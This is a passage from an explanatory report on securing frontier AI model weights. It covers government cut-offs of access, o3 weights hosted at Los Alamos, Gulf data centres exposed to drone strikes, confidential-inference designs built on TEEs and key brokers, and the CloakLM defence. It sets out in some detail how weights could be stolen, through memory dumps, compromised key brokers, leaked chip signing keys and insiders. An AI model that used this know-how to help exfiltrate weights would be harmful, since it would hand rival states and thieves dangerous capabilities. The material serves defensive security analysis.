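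The same facts give customers a reason not to depend on the model. A power company that used Fable 5 to find weaknesses in its own network lost access without notice and through no fault of its own, and no contract could oblige Anthropic to break the law. Attackers were less affected because they could use open-weight models, which no order can recall. The outage was short and may have been a one-off, but Woodward and Rogoyski think governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works, and the restrictions on GPT-5.6 in the same month support that view.

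The two positions conflict less over where weights should be than over how a government uses its power to cut off access. Under the Diffusion Rule, foreigners were expected to go without the weights because they could rely on the interface. Each sudden cut-off makes that bargain less attractive. Customers then turn to models that no one can withdraw, or ask for closed weights to be hosted in their own countries, which brings the physical and legal risks of foreign sites. A government that wants to keep weights in few places therefore has a reason to use its power over access rarely and predictably.

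Woodward and Rogoyski recommend published criteria and schemes that preserve access for allied security agencies and operators of critical systems even when others lose it. Mayer Brown suggests that the Bureau could publish the technical thresholds that concern it, so that developers know in advance which models it might restrict. Developers could also verify who their customers are, which would let them obey a narrow order without cutting off everyone. This would not have helped with the June order, which covered every foreigner, but it would have spared most users if the government had named only the people or countries it feared. Better verification would also make it easier for a government to cut off a single country, which foreign customers may find more worrying than a worldwide outage that hurts Americans too.

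## Weights sent to chosen sites: Los Alamos and the Gulf

A customer that fears losing a closed model can ask for a copy of the weights, but the US government is one of the few with the standing to get one. In May 2025, it received the weights of OpenAI's o3 model at Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. This was a year before it barred foreigners from Fable 5. Also in May 2025, it agreed to large AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, which would put American models on foreign territory.

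### Briefcases to Los Alamos

OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (January 2025) announced that OpenAI and Microsoft would install o1 or another OpenAI reasoning model (one that works through a problem in steps before answering) on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Scientists from Los Alamos and the other two main nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share Venado. For nuclear security work, OpenAI promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice from its researchers with security clearances.

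According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, OpenAI's representatives arrived at Los Alamos in May with armed guards, carrying the weights of o3 in locked metal briefcases. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed in August that o3 was running on Venado, but did not describe the delivery. The later SL5 draft also requires physical media for large transfers between sites, because a network link that can carry weights in can usually carry them out.

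Venado has 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper superchips, each pairing an ordinary processor with an accelerator. Anthropic's main cluster at Amazon has hundreds of thousands of chips, but running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. At first, scientists used the model for many kinds of research. In 2025 the laboratory moved the whole machine to a classified network and reserved it for national security work, such as studying how plutonium ages and guarding against biological threats.

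Los Alamos National Laboratory hosts the weights. A contractor, Triad National Security, manages the laboratory for the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge of the American nuclear arsenal. Scientists type questions at their desktop computers and get text back, so they have no need to open the weights. Copying the files would require an administrator's access or something similar, and neither OpenAI's announcement nor the laboratory's gives the number of people who have it. But Los Alamos has guarded nuclear secrets for 80 years, and its physical security and vetting are probably stricter than those of most commercial hosts.

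### What isolation gains and costs

Venado has no connection to the wider internet, so a thief abroad has no direct route to the weights. OpenAI also does not automatically see what the scientists ask and can't switch the model off from California. Scientists at Livermore and Sandia use the same machine, and a classified network presumably carries their requests to Los Alamos. Isolation from the internet does not stop an insider at any of the three laboratories.

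The same barrier keeps the developer from updating the model directly. When Anthropic had to fix the safeguards of Fable 5 in June 2026, it changed a service that it ran itself. To fix a flaw in o3 on Venado, OpenAI would need the laboratory to accept, check and install new files. Replacing o3 with a better model would also require another delivery. If Venado still runs o3, its scientists are using a model from early 2025, and open-weight models have probably caught up with it since.

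Misuse is also harder to monitor on a classified network. A developer that serves a model through an API can look for signs of misuse and block an account, but on a classified network only people the government admits can look. OpenAI's review of use cases therefore depends on what the laboratory tells OpenAI's cleared researchers. If OpenAI wanted to recall the weights, it could ask the laboratory to delete them but would have little means of checking that the laboratory had done so.

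These losses matter less for proliferation at Los Alamos than they would elsewhere, because the holder is the developer's own government, which already has nuclear weapons and strong reasons to keep the model from other states. A thief also gains less from the copy as it ages.

Vox reported that the move to the secure network left scientists on a number of research projects with no access. Largely for that reason, the laboratory planned two more AI supercomputers for summer 2026, one for weapons research and one for less secret science. An isolated machine cannot easily serve both groups, so the laboratory needs a second machine and, if both run a closed model, a second copy of the weights.

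### The case for a model no vendor can withdraw

Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox, "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it." Such dependence is the best argument for a government to hold its own copy of the weights. If weapons research relies on a model, the developer can interrupt that research by going bankrupt, changing its terms or objecting to a use. An objection is plausible, since the Pentagon and Anthropic were feuding publicly in early 2026. A government with a working copy can continue the research during a contract dispute.

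The objection is that withdrawal is one of the few checks a developer has on how a government uses its model. A promise to review use cases is worth less if the developer cannot stop a use it rejects. Defenders can answer that an elected government, rather than a private company, should decide what its weapons laboratories do. That is fair, but it relies on legislators and courts being able to see the work, and they see less of it on a classified network.

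A copy also protects its holder for only a limited time. Supercomputers at Los Alamos now last about three to five years, so Venado, built in 2024, will probably need a successor by 2029. The weights can move to a new machine in minutes, but the government may need OpenAI's help to adapt the software that runs them efficiently. Without that help, it could run the weights only slowly or on ageing hardware.

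The US government may need such a copy less than other governments do, because it can use American law to press an American company for continued service, which the French government cannot do. Foreign governments have more reason to want the weights of a closed American model, but they are much less likely to get them.

### What has been built in the Gulf

The United States offered the UAE a different arrangement, in which American companies would operate large data centres on Emirati soil. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, two days after the Trump administration said it would drop the Diffusion Rule. Under that rule, an Emirati company would normally have been refused frontier weights.

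The first gigawatt is a $30 billion project called Stargate UAE. G42, an Emirati AI company, is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it, according to Converge Digest. OpenAI could therefore update the model, watch for misuse and shut the service down, all powers it gave up at Los Alamos. The land, the building and the power supply would remain under Emirati control.

Construction began in 2025. Kamel (2025), in *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*, reported that builders had poured more than 100,000 cubic metres of concrete for the first 200 megawatts of capacity. In September 2026, that capacity was still due by the end of the year, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). In late October, Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, still described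 the campus as planned and noted that at full size it could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand.

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (August 2026) discussed the Saudi and Emirati agreements together and treated both as projects that might not happen.

The first phase was still unfinished in September, so descriptions of its workloads were only plans. The partners expect it to answer users' requests with little delay and to support scientific research and industries such as energy. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said the full gigawatt of capacity, once completed, could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the world's most advanced models. OpenAI already has customers there. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reported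 a series of agreements with the Abu Dhabi government, state investors and energy companies.

In return for Nvidia chips and other American technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States. These terms affect the security of weights only indirectly, by keeping Chinese companies further from the machines. They do not specify who may copy a model or how many copies the campus may hold. The framework between the two governments may go further, and OpenAI can set its own rules as an operator.

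### Four risks of a foreign site

A Brookings paper sorts the dangers of building frontier data centres abroad into four groups, but does not yet estimate how likely each danger is. The paper is the first from a nine-month project funded by Google.org.

The first risks are theft and sabotage. A frontier data centre keeps weights, chips, training data and software in one place, and an intruder might copy them, damage them or gain hidden access that lets them manipulate the models. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) adds that many companies abroad rent space in shared buildings, where an American developer's machines may stand next to a Chinese tenant's. Landlords rarely advertise who their other tenants are, and short-term local contractors do much of the maintenance. A campus built for a few American tenants avoids unknown neighbours but still needs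 local technicians.

Legal compulsion by a host government is harder to guard against, because it can reach people who are following every security rule. The government may have lawful power to make a company disclose data or change how it operates. In Abu Dhabi, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan controls G42, the site's builder and OpenAI's landlord, and is also the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. If G42 and the state wanted the same thing, OpenAI could hardly turn to either for protection against the other, though these ties are not evidence that Tahnoun wants the weights.

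Dependency grows with investment. If American developers come to rely on large foreign sites, the host country can use that reliance in a diplomatic dispute, because the developers cannot quickly rebuild the capacity at home. Brookings compares this with the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips, but accepts that data centres are unlikely to become so concentrated. In the UAE, both sides would have leverage, since the host could cut the power and Washington could stop the supply of chips. OpenAI may also come to depend on Gulf money. Lee reported that regional funds were discussing taking part in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

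The last risk is physical attack. A host government that promises not to seize a data centre still can't guarantee that a third country won't bomb it. Hardened buildings, jamming equipment and air defences are expensive and may not stop repeated attacks by cheap drones.

### The strikes of 1 March 2026

Iran attacked its Gulf neighbours with missiles and drones within days of the start of the American and Israeli war against it. On 1 March drones damaged three Amazon data centres. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported Amazon's statement that two in the UAE were "directly struck" and that a strike near the third, in Bahrain, damaged its infrastructure. Fire-fighting systems then caused water damage as well. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards had targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and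 intelligence operations.

Amazon divides each cloud region into availability zones, groups of data centres meant to fail separately, so that a fire or power cut in one leaves the others working. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* reports that the strikes defeated this design by disabling two of the UAE's three zones at once. Suppose each zone can handle 100 units of work and normally carries 60. If one fails, the other two can handle all 180 units. If two fail, the remaining zone can handle only 100, leaving 80 that the region cannot run. Mike Chapple, an IT professor at Notre Dame, made the same point about capacity to Fortune (2026).

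In April, Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* reported that Amazon had advised customers to move what they could access to other regions and restore the rest from remote backups, which were the customers' own responsibility. In September, Amazon said it could not restore anything held only in one of the UAE zones, according to a notice quoted in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). The Bahrain region was effectively offline. Most customers had restarted elsewhere, using backups or data that had stayed accessible.

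Customers with a recent copy of their data in another region were delayed, but those without one lost their data permanently. A legal right to switch providers would not have helped them on 2 March. Some organisations may have had no good option, because laws that require data to stay in the country can prohibit foreign backups, and two of the three domestic zones failed together.

Weights are unusual in this respect because the developer almost always has another copy. The reports of the strikes describe lost services and customer data but no lost models. If a frontier model had been running in one of the buildings, its developer could have restarted it wherever it had enough suitable chips. Those chips are scarcer than copies of the weights, so a developer that lost a 200-megawatt site during a shortage might be unable to serve the site's users even if its weights were safe in five other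 places.

A strike can nevertheless expose weights to theft. After an attack, guards may leave, doors and alarms may fail, and repair and salvage crews need access to rooms previously closed to them. Encryption protects drives in the rubble if the key is stored elsewhere. The developer may have little time to prepare. The Amazon sites were hit soon after the war began.

In April, Iran's armed forces published a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target, with a map of its supposed location. Two people told Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked. The UAE now expects to spread most of the campus across the country, add air defences and put some facilities underground, Reuters' sources said, according to The Straits Times. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

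Dispersing computing capacity protects it because one raid can no longer destroy it all. But dispersal may make the weights less secure, since each site that runs a model needs its own copy and its own guards. Building underground protects both, since rock keeps out drones and intruders, but it costs more and takes longer.

### Which workloads, and on what conditions

Brookings says some frontier data centres are already abroad and serve users well. It argues that the useful question is therefore which assets and workloads may go to which countries, and on what conditions, rather than whether such centres should ever be abroad. The answer would depend on who operates the site, how closely the host country's aims match America's, and which weaknesses contracts, diplomacy or technology can fix.

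Workloads differ a good deal in what a site has to hold and what its owner stands to lose.

| Workload | What the site holds | If someone steals it | If the site is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering users' requests | Weights of a model already on sale | The thief gets a lead that may last less than a year | Service can move if there are spare chips elsewhere |
| Training a new model | Unfinished weights, data and methods | The methods may stay useful longer than the model | The developer loses all work since its last outside copy |
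| Research with unreleased models | The newest weights and research code | The thief gets the developer's whole lead | Research slows until the developer finds other machines |
| Secret government work | Weights and state secrets | The secrets may matter more than the model | Anything without a backup at another cleared site is gone |

Brookings considers training and research the most sensitive work to send abroad. The technical case for sending them is also the weakest. Users notice the delay when answers come from far away, so it helps to run a finished model near them, but a training run works as well in Texas as in Abu Dhabi. The Gulf attracts training projects with cheap energy, quick permits and government money, at a time when some American states are moving to halt new data centres.

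A government could therefore allow released models in the Gulf and keep training and unreleased models at home. It could set conditions on the models it allows: an American operator, no shared buildings, encryption keys held outside the host country and, if the technology proves good enough, machines whose contents even the operator cannot read. It might also require a developer to have spare capacity elsewhere before moving important work to the site.

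Such a policy still leaves the weights of commercial models abroad, and the newest are the most worth stealing. Keeping those in the United States for their first six months or year would reduce the risk of theft, but it would be hard to reconcile with Ellison's promise of the world's most advanced models. The operators could honour that promise by sending requests for the newest model to the United States and running older ones in Abu Dhabi. Emirati users would then get slightly slower answers from the best model and would depend on a cable and American permission to reach it.

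## Anthropic and Irregular's design for confidential inference

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how to use confidential computing to run inference (using a finished model to answer requests) on machines whose operator cannot read the model's weights. Pattern Labs is an AI security company now called Irregular. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote RAND's report on weights, and Irregular presents the design as a fuller version of what RAND described only briefly.

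The design is a sketch with a list of principles and risks, and it does not describe how Anthropic runs Claude. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on a later academic system for private use of language models, calls it a "high-level design".

### A host that nobody has to trust

The design involves a developer that owns the weights, a user with a private prompt, and a host. Each wants to keep its secrets from the other two, so the weights and the prompt are readable only inside a TEE, the isolated area of the chip.

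Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the attacker controls everything outside that area, including the operating system, the storage, the network and the software that divides a machine among customers. The attacker may be a foreign hacker, a bribed technician or the host company itself. Habryka and Karnofsky disagreed about whether a cloud company's staff count as insiders, but that question matters much less here because the design treats all of them as hostile.

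Pattern Labs and Anthropic adopt the goal of the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, that reading a TEE's memory should not be "economically or logically viable" for the machine's operator. This goal is weaker than what the design assumes. A state that wants a frontier model may easily afford an attack that makes no economic sense for a criminal.

They also leave out training, backups and the links between accelerators, all of which a real service for a frontier model would have to protect.

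### One request, step by step

Suppose a developer wants to run its model on a rented machine in Paris, where a lawyer will ask it to summarise a contract.

The first step is to write the program that will run inside the TEE. It only loads a model, runs it and returns the answer, and the same program can serve many models. The program file isn't encrypted, so it must contain none of the developer's secrets. The developer and the host both need to read the source code, because a dishonest author could make the program send out the weights or the prompts. They also need to know that the finished program matches the source code. One way to check is a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the same source code and gets an identical file. Without such a check, an attacker who took over the build machine could add a hidden function, and the program would still pass every later step.

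The developer then encrypts the weights and uploads them to the host's ordinary storage. The developer doesn't have to trust the host at this point, but a dishonest host could keep the encrypted file for years, hoping that someone leaks the key or breaks the cipher. The larger danger may be the developer's own readable copy, which normally exists wherever it finished training the model. For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying that copy after encryption, or training inside a TEE so that even the developer's staff never handle readable weights.

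Next, the host starts the program in a TEE, and the hardware produces an attestation, a signed document containing hashes (short fingerprints) of the program and of the software that started it. The document also contains a new public key, whose private counterpart stays in the TEE. On Nvidia's chips, the factory fuses the signing key into the silicon and no software can read it, according to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. The developer has to trust the chip maker to keep the signing keys secret and to build chips that compute the hashes correctly. An attacker with a leaked signing key could make an ordinary machine pass as a protected one.

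Someone also has to check the attestation. Nvidia runs a service that compares attestations with records of unmodified hardware and firmware. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that the AI developer relies on Intel's equivalent service for its encrypted product. A developer that uses such a service trusts a chip maker for both the chip and the check, and a dishonest or hacked service could approve a fake machine.

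The developer's key broker holds the key to the weights. If the signature is valid and the fingerprints match an approved program, the broker encrypts that key with the public key from the document and sends it back. Only the TEE that produced the document can decrypt the reply, so the host can relay it but can't use it. This step depends on trusting whoever runs the broker or can change its rules. A dishonest person in that position can approve their own program or decrypt the weights directly, without attacking a chip.

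When the developer retires a program because of a security flaw, it must also update the broker's rules so that the program can no longer get the key. Otherwise an attacker could run the old version and use the flaw to reach the weights. The broker must also deny the key to a TEE in debugging mode, which lets people observe the program as it runs.

Once the program has the key, it decrypts the weights inside the TEE. The developer then relies on the chip to keep the operating system out of the protected memory. A flaw in the chip, its firmware or its driver could expose the weights to the host even if every earlier check passed.

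In the simpler version, the host decrypts the lawyer's prompt and passes it into the TEE. This keeps the weights secret but lets the host read the contract. With end-to-end encryption, the lawyer's software checks the attestation itself and encrypts the prompt so that only the TEE can decrypt it. The lawyer then has to trust that the program doesn't store the contract or send it elsewhere, and can verify this only if users can inspect the source code.

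End-to-end encryption has a drawback for safety, because the developer can't read the prompts either. The developer could no longer look for customers who use the model to plan cyberattacks, unless the approved program checked for them inside the TEE.

Finally, the program encrypts the answer and sends it out through the host's software, which can delay or block it but can't read it. The audit of the program matters most here, because a channel that carries answers could also carry weights. They could leak through code written by a dishonest author or through a bug in the code that reads incoming data. Encryption would make such a leak harder to notice from outside, since stolen weights and a contract summary would both look like random data. An outside observer could still measure how much data was leaving, so a limit on outbound data remains useful.

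### Where the keys are kept

A host that runs the key broker can undo most of this protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three locations.

| Where the broker runs | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| In the host's cloud, as a standard service | Easiest to set up, often with built-in support for attestation | The host, or anyone who takes over the developer's account there, could decrypt the weights |
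| On the developer's own machine, elsewhere | The host can't change the rules | The developer has to build a secure broker, and requests for the key cross an outside network |
| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves the protected area | Difficult to build; some TEEs have nowhere to keep a key when they restart |

With the most convenient option, the developer must again trust the host's promises. Running the broker on the developer's own machine is best for portability, because one broker can serve machines at several clouds and the developer can use the same encrypted file everywhere. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic think RAND's SL4 rule that the key must never leave the TEE effectively requires the broker to run inside the TEE. That rules out a shared file and makes moving a model slower.

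A broker that logs every release of the key also gives a developer with many hosts a record of where and when machines decrypted the weights. The EU's code of practice calls for developers to register every device that stores weights, and this record would help them keep the register accurate. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the broker offline except when an approved machine needs the key. This shortens the time in which an intruder could misuse the broker, but a machine that crashed at night might have to wait for someone to connect the broker.

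### Why protecting the CPU is not enough

TEEs on CPUs are much older than those on AI chips. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by the blogger elsiejang1, dates Intel's to 2015 and AMD's to 2017. But in an AI server, the CPU mostly directs the work, and the weights are in the accelerator's memory. If only the CPU has a TEE, an attacker who can read the accelerator's memory still gets the weights. Tools for debugging the accelerator or measuring its performance may also reveal what it is processing.

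Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to extend the protection. In the native design, the accelerator has its own TEE. The strictest form keeps the weights encrypted until they reach the accelerator, and the CPU only passes them along. In a looser form, a TEE on the CPU decrypts the weights, then re-encrypts them before sending them to the accelerator. The looser form depends on two TEEs, and a flaw in either could expose the weights.

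The bridged design is for accelerators without a TEE. Hardware in the host machine ensures that only the CPU's TEE can communicate with the accelerator. Alternatively, the TEE can cover a whole virtual machine that has the accelerator attached, but this puts an entire operating system inside the protected area and gives an attacker more software to exploit.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic admit that bridging is "not airtight". The weights travel from the CPU to the accelerator unencrypted, and some side-channel attacks may succeed. The accelerator still needs memory encryption, internal isolation and a way to switch off its debugging tools. A chip not designed for confidential computing may lack some of these.

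The native design also has acknowledged weaknesses. The chip or its firmware may contain a flaw, someone may tamper with the hardware before delivery, and an attacker with physical access may get around the isolation. But the design still closes the security gap between the CPU and the accelerator, so it is the better choice where developers can get suitable chips. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, which run much of Claude's workload, did not support the native design in early 2026.

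### Nvidia's protection from the H100 to Rubin

At an industry workshop, elsiejang1 heard that Nvidia began work on confidential computing for GPUs around 2019 because one customer asked for it. The Hopper-generation H100 became the first GPU with the feature in July 2023, and general availability followed in 2024.

The H100's protection controls who can read the GPU's memory but does not encrypt the contents, so anyone who bypassed the access controls could read the weights. Some of the messages that coordinate the work also stay readable, and the timing of memory transfers might leak information. According to Elsiejang1, Hopper GPUs do not support confidential computing for large-scale training.

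Blackwell's server versions can protect up to eight GPUs working on one model and encrypt the traffic between them. Rubin protects all 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in a rack, and VentureBeat reports that it encrypts traffic on every data connection within the rack. Volume production of Rubin began in June 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia ramps up production of Vera Rubin* (2026), so many hosts will still have older hardware for some time.

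Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CLOAKLM*, point out that Nvidia's system does not encrypt traffic between racks, and that a single machine without confidential computing breaks the protection for a model spread across many machines. They also explain that the GPU's memory is unencrypted because decrypting the weights for every token would slow the chip down too much.

In October 2026, Nvidia introduced Confidential Bare Metal. Developers of frontier models can use it on dedicated servers owned by cloud companies or other businesses, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). Nvidia says the developer operates and verifies the environment itself, while the owner of the machines stays outside the trusted boundary. This suits Anthropic's growing use of bare-metal machines.

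Published figures for the delay that confidential inference adds vary. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, describes a prototype that used an H100 with a protected AMD processor. The prototype added less than 1 per cent to the delay for a 32-billion-parameter model with long inputs, though nobody had audited its security. Jain and colleagues cite other tests in which the extra delay was about 10 to 20 per cent.

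Nvidia tested confidential computing on a Blackwell server running Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model with 397 billion parameters, and advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance. In its detailed results, confidential computing reduced output by 1.0 to 7.5 per cent, depending on input length and the number of simultaneous requests. Only two of the 14 settings reached 98 per cent, and the average loss was about 3.9 per cent. Nvidia also measured the delay before the first token of an answer but left it out of its results table.

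The losses arise because the machine has to encrypt data on its way to the GPU and do extra work each time it gives the GPU a task. That fixed work is a smaller share of a long calculation, which helps explain why Nvidia's losses were generally smaller with long inputs. The losses also depend on software, and Nvidia had adapted some of the serving programs to reduce them. At the average loss in Nvidia's test, a developer that needs 1,000 GPUs would need about 1,040 with protection switched on. That is a real expense during a chip shortage but small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. At a loss of 20 per cent, the developer would need 1,250 and might well reserve the protection for its most sensitive models.

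### CloakLM: scrambling the weights instead

For machines without such hardware, or with it switched off, Jain and colleagues propose CloakLM, a software defence that makes it harder to reconstruct a model from a stolen copy of the GPU's memory. Serving programs normally load a model's layers in order and keep each block of weights together, so a thief can work out the model's structure from the position of the data. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters the weights across the memory, while the serving program keeps a private map of their locations. CloakLM also fills the connection between the CPU and the GPU with harmless traffic, which slows down anyone copying data over it.

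Jain and colleagues make nearly the opposite assumptions from Anthropic. They trust the operating system, the drivers and the hypervisor, which divides a machine among customers. They defend against someone outside the serving software, such as another tenant or a technician, who copies the GPU's memory or intercepts data on its way there. Anyone who controls the trusted software can read the map and defeat the defence.

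On a rented virtual machine, the cloud company runs the hypervisor, so CloakLM does not protect the weights from a cloud company that decides to take them. The assumption is more reasonable on a bare-metal server, where the developer installs nearly all the software itself.

Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on Nvidia L40S GPUs, which are much smaller than the accelerators that run frontier models. They used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 with 14 billion and 30 billion, and tried two attacks that other researchers had published.

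In one test, researchers copied the GPU's memory and tried to rebuild the model from it. They rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of a Llama model in about eight hours without CloakLM, but could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in the same time with it. The test was demanding in one respect, because they assumed the attacker already knew the model's architecture and had a correct answer to check guesses against.

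The other attack intercepts data between the CPU and the GPU and requires special equipment, so they emulated it in software. They also used a far simpler target, a small network that sorts inputs into two classes. Without CloakLM, the copy obtained was about 90 per cent accurate. With the layers shuffled, accuracy fell to about 50 per cent, no better than chance.

CloakLM caused no measurable slowdown once a model was running. The extra traffic lengthened loading by 9 seconds for the smallest model and 36 seconds for the largest. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model would take about 20 minutes longer to load, which a developer could tolerate if it rarely restarted machines. Scattering the weights added about 1.5 seconds per GPU. An operator can repeat the scattering while the model runs to hinder someone who watches for a long time, but doing so too often slows the service.

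Jain and colleagues describe their aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy", so by their measure the defence succeeds if rebuilding a stolen model costs more than training an equivalent one. The experiments show only that two existing attacks failed, which doesn't establish this. One attack had an eight-hour limit, and neither was designed with CloakLM in mind. A state with a complete copy of the memory could work on it for months. CloakLM is therefore best used in addition to confidential computing, since it makes unencrypted GPU memory less useful to someone who gets past the access controls. It is a weak substitute for confidential computing at a site where the host itself is the main concern.

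### What the design does for portability

Under the design, a developer adds a host by sending it an encrypted file and telling the key broker to accept its machines. The developer then relies on the chip maker, the people who write and check the program, and whoever controls the keys, rather than on the honesty of each host's administrators. These parties are the same for every host with the same chips, so the developer can examine them once and spend more on doing it well.

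This changes how risk grows with the number of hosts. In the earlier illustration, one host had a 2 per cent yearly chance of losing the weights, and ten independent hosts had an 18.3 per cent chance. Suppose TEEs prevent nine in ten of those losses, but the program and the key broker add a 1 per cent risk shared by all the hosts. The risk is then 1 − 0.99 × 0.998, or about 1.2 per cent, with one host and 1 − 0.99 × 0.998¹⁰, or about 3.0 per cent, with ten. The nine extra hosts add less than two percentage points, compared with about sixteen without TEEs. These figures assume that TEEs prevent nine in ten losses, which nobody has measured, and researchers have published physical attacks on current hardware.

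Leaving a host also becomes easier, because the developer can withdraw the host's access to the key and worry less about whether it has deleted every encrypted file. Withdrawing access does not immediately stop a machine that already has the weights in memory, because attestation typically happens only once, when the machine starts. A developer that wants a quicker cut-off has to make the program regularly request the broker's permission to continue.

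In exchange for this freedom, the developer becomes more dependent on its chip maker, because switching to another kind of accelerator may mean accepting the weaker bridged design. A flaw in Nvidia's protection could also affect all the hosts at once, and moving the model between them would not help.

Customers and foreign governments gain less, because they want assurance that the model will keep running. A host can still switch off its machines, and the developer can still withhold the key. If the US government repeated its order of June 2026, a model hosted in Europe might run until its next restart and then stay encrypted.

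## Closed models on customers' own machines

With confidential computing, a developer can add cloud hosts without having to trust their administrators. Some customers want to run a closed model on their own machines in their own data centre. The developer must then protect the weights from the customer, who owns the building, employs the guards and can open the server at any time.

Customers have practical reasons to ask for closed models on their own machines. Haslam (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* that large companies were worried about their intellectual property, and that servers cut off from the internet had become vital to some big users of AI. According to Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, a company that must keep its work on its own premises can often use only open models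 or ones it builds itself.

### Nvidia's division of control

Nvidia also sells technology for protecting closed models on customers' machines, which it describes in a blueprint called *Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Self-Hosted Virtual Machines*, last updated in June 2026. The model arrives encrypted, and a key service releases the key only to a machine that passes attestation, much as in Anthropic and Irregular's design. Nvidia argues that an API protects the developer's model and open weights protect the customer's data, while confidential computing on the customer's machines protects both. A heavy user would also depend less on a developer's metered prices and could predict its costs better.

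Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* divides control among seven parties, of which four matter most for the weights.

| Party | What it controls | What it must not get |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The encrypted model, the software it runs in and the conditions for releasing the key | Access to the customer's systems, stored data or operating logs |
| Customer, as owner of the data | Who may use the model, where answers go, and what anyone may log or keep | Readable weights, keys or details of the model |
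| Platform operator | Servers, firmware, storage and network | Readable weights, keys or the memory of the running program |
| Key-release authority | The key service and the records it checks attestations against | Administration of the host machines |

In a customer's own data centre, the customer's IT department may operate the platform. Someone else then has to be the key-release authority, just as a cloud host should not run the developer's key broker.

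Before it allows the release of a key, the provider can verify that the chips are genuine and running the approved software. The customer can use the same evidence to confirm that the program on its servers is the one it agreed to. The two agree on signed files, permitted network connections, logging rules and the conditions for releasing the key, without having to show each other all their source code. Nvidia says that for sensitive data, the customer may still want an outside audit or a review of the source code.

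The customer has good reason to check, since its own administrators can't look inside the program it is installing. Nvidia warns that whoever runs the machines cannot assume a workload is benign, because it may contain malicious code or try to break out of its protected area. A bank that installs a closed model has to rely largely on its network rules to keep the program from sending data anywhere it shouldn't.

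The provider gives up two safeguards in return. As at Los Alamos, it cannot look for misuse, and it also loses control of the network around the weights. RAND's limit on outbound data works because a developer or a trusted host can enforce it from outside, but here the customer decides where outputs go. A provider that wants such a limit has to build it into the approved program, where a flaw might disable it.

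The blueprint also doesn't protect against a malicious software image from the provider, flaws in the program that runs the model, a corrupt administrator of the key service, side channels (clues such as timing or power use) or physical attack. The operator can also switch the machine off. Nvidia's promise in the introduction that the provider "retains exclusive control of model weights and source code" holds only against people who work through software.

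Nvidia's published example of a tested configuration uses the RTX PRO 6000, a server card with far less memory than the racks that run frontier models. The blueprint should in principle work on larger machines, since Nvidia's protection now extends across many GPUs, but the example doesn't show that it works for the models developers most want to guard.

### Which developers offer it

*AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, December 2026) reported that Amazon's cloud division and Anthropic were taking frontier models into customers' own data centres. OpenAI had already put o3 on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, but this was for a government laboratory rather than a product available to any company. The partners that Nvidia lists for its confidential-computing designs sell servers, operating software and key management. They include Dell, Cisco,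 Red Hat and Fortanix, but none of the developers of the leading closed models.

The term "on-premises" can cover quite different arrangements. If Amazon owns the machines, administers them and controls entry to the room, the customer mainly provides the space, and the weights are about as exposed as in a small Amazon data centre. If the customer owns and administers the machines, protection of the weights depends entirely on the chips. The developer can use the same key service in both cases.

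A customer that mainly wants privacy may not need the weights in its building. The Canadian developer Cohere sells Model Vault, a service that gives each customer its own hosted copy of a model. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reported in September that Cohere had added confidential computing so that neither Cohere nor the cloud company could see the customer's data. Cohere plans to publish the software that serves the model, and outside auditors could then check that it does not log or leak prompts. This setup gives the customer much of the privacy it would have on its own machines and leaves the weights with a host that Cohere chose, but the customer has no physical control over the service.

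### Attacks by someone who can reach the machine

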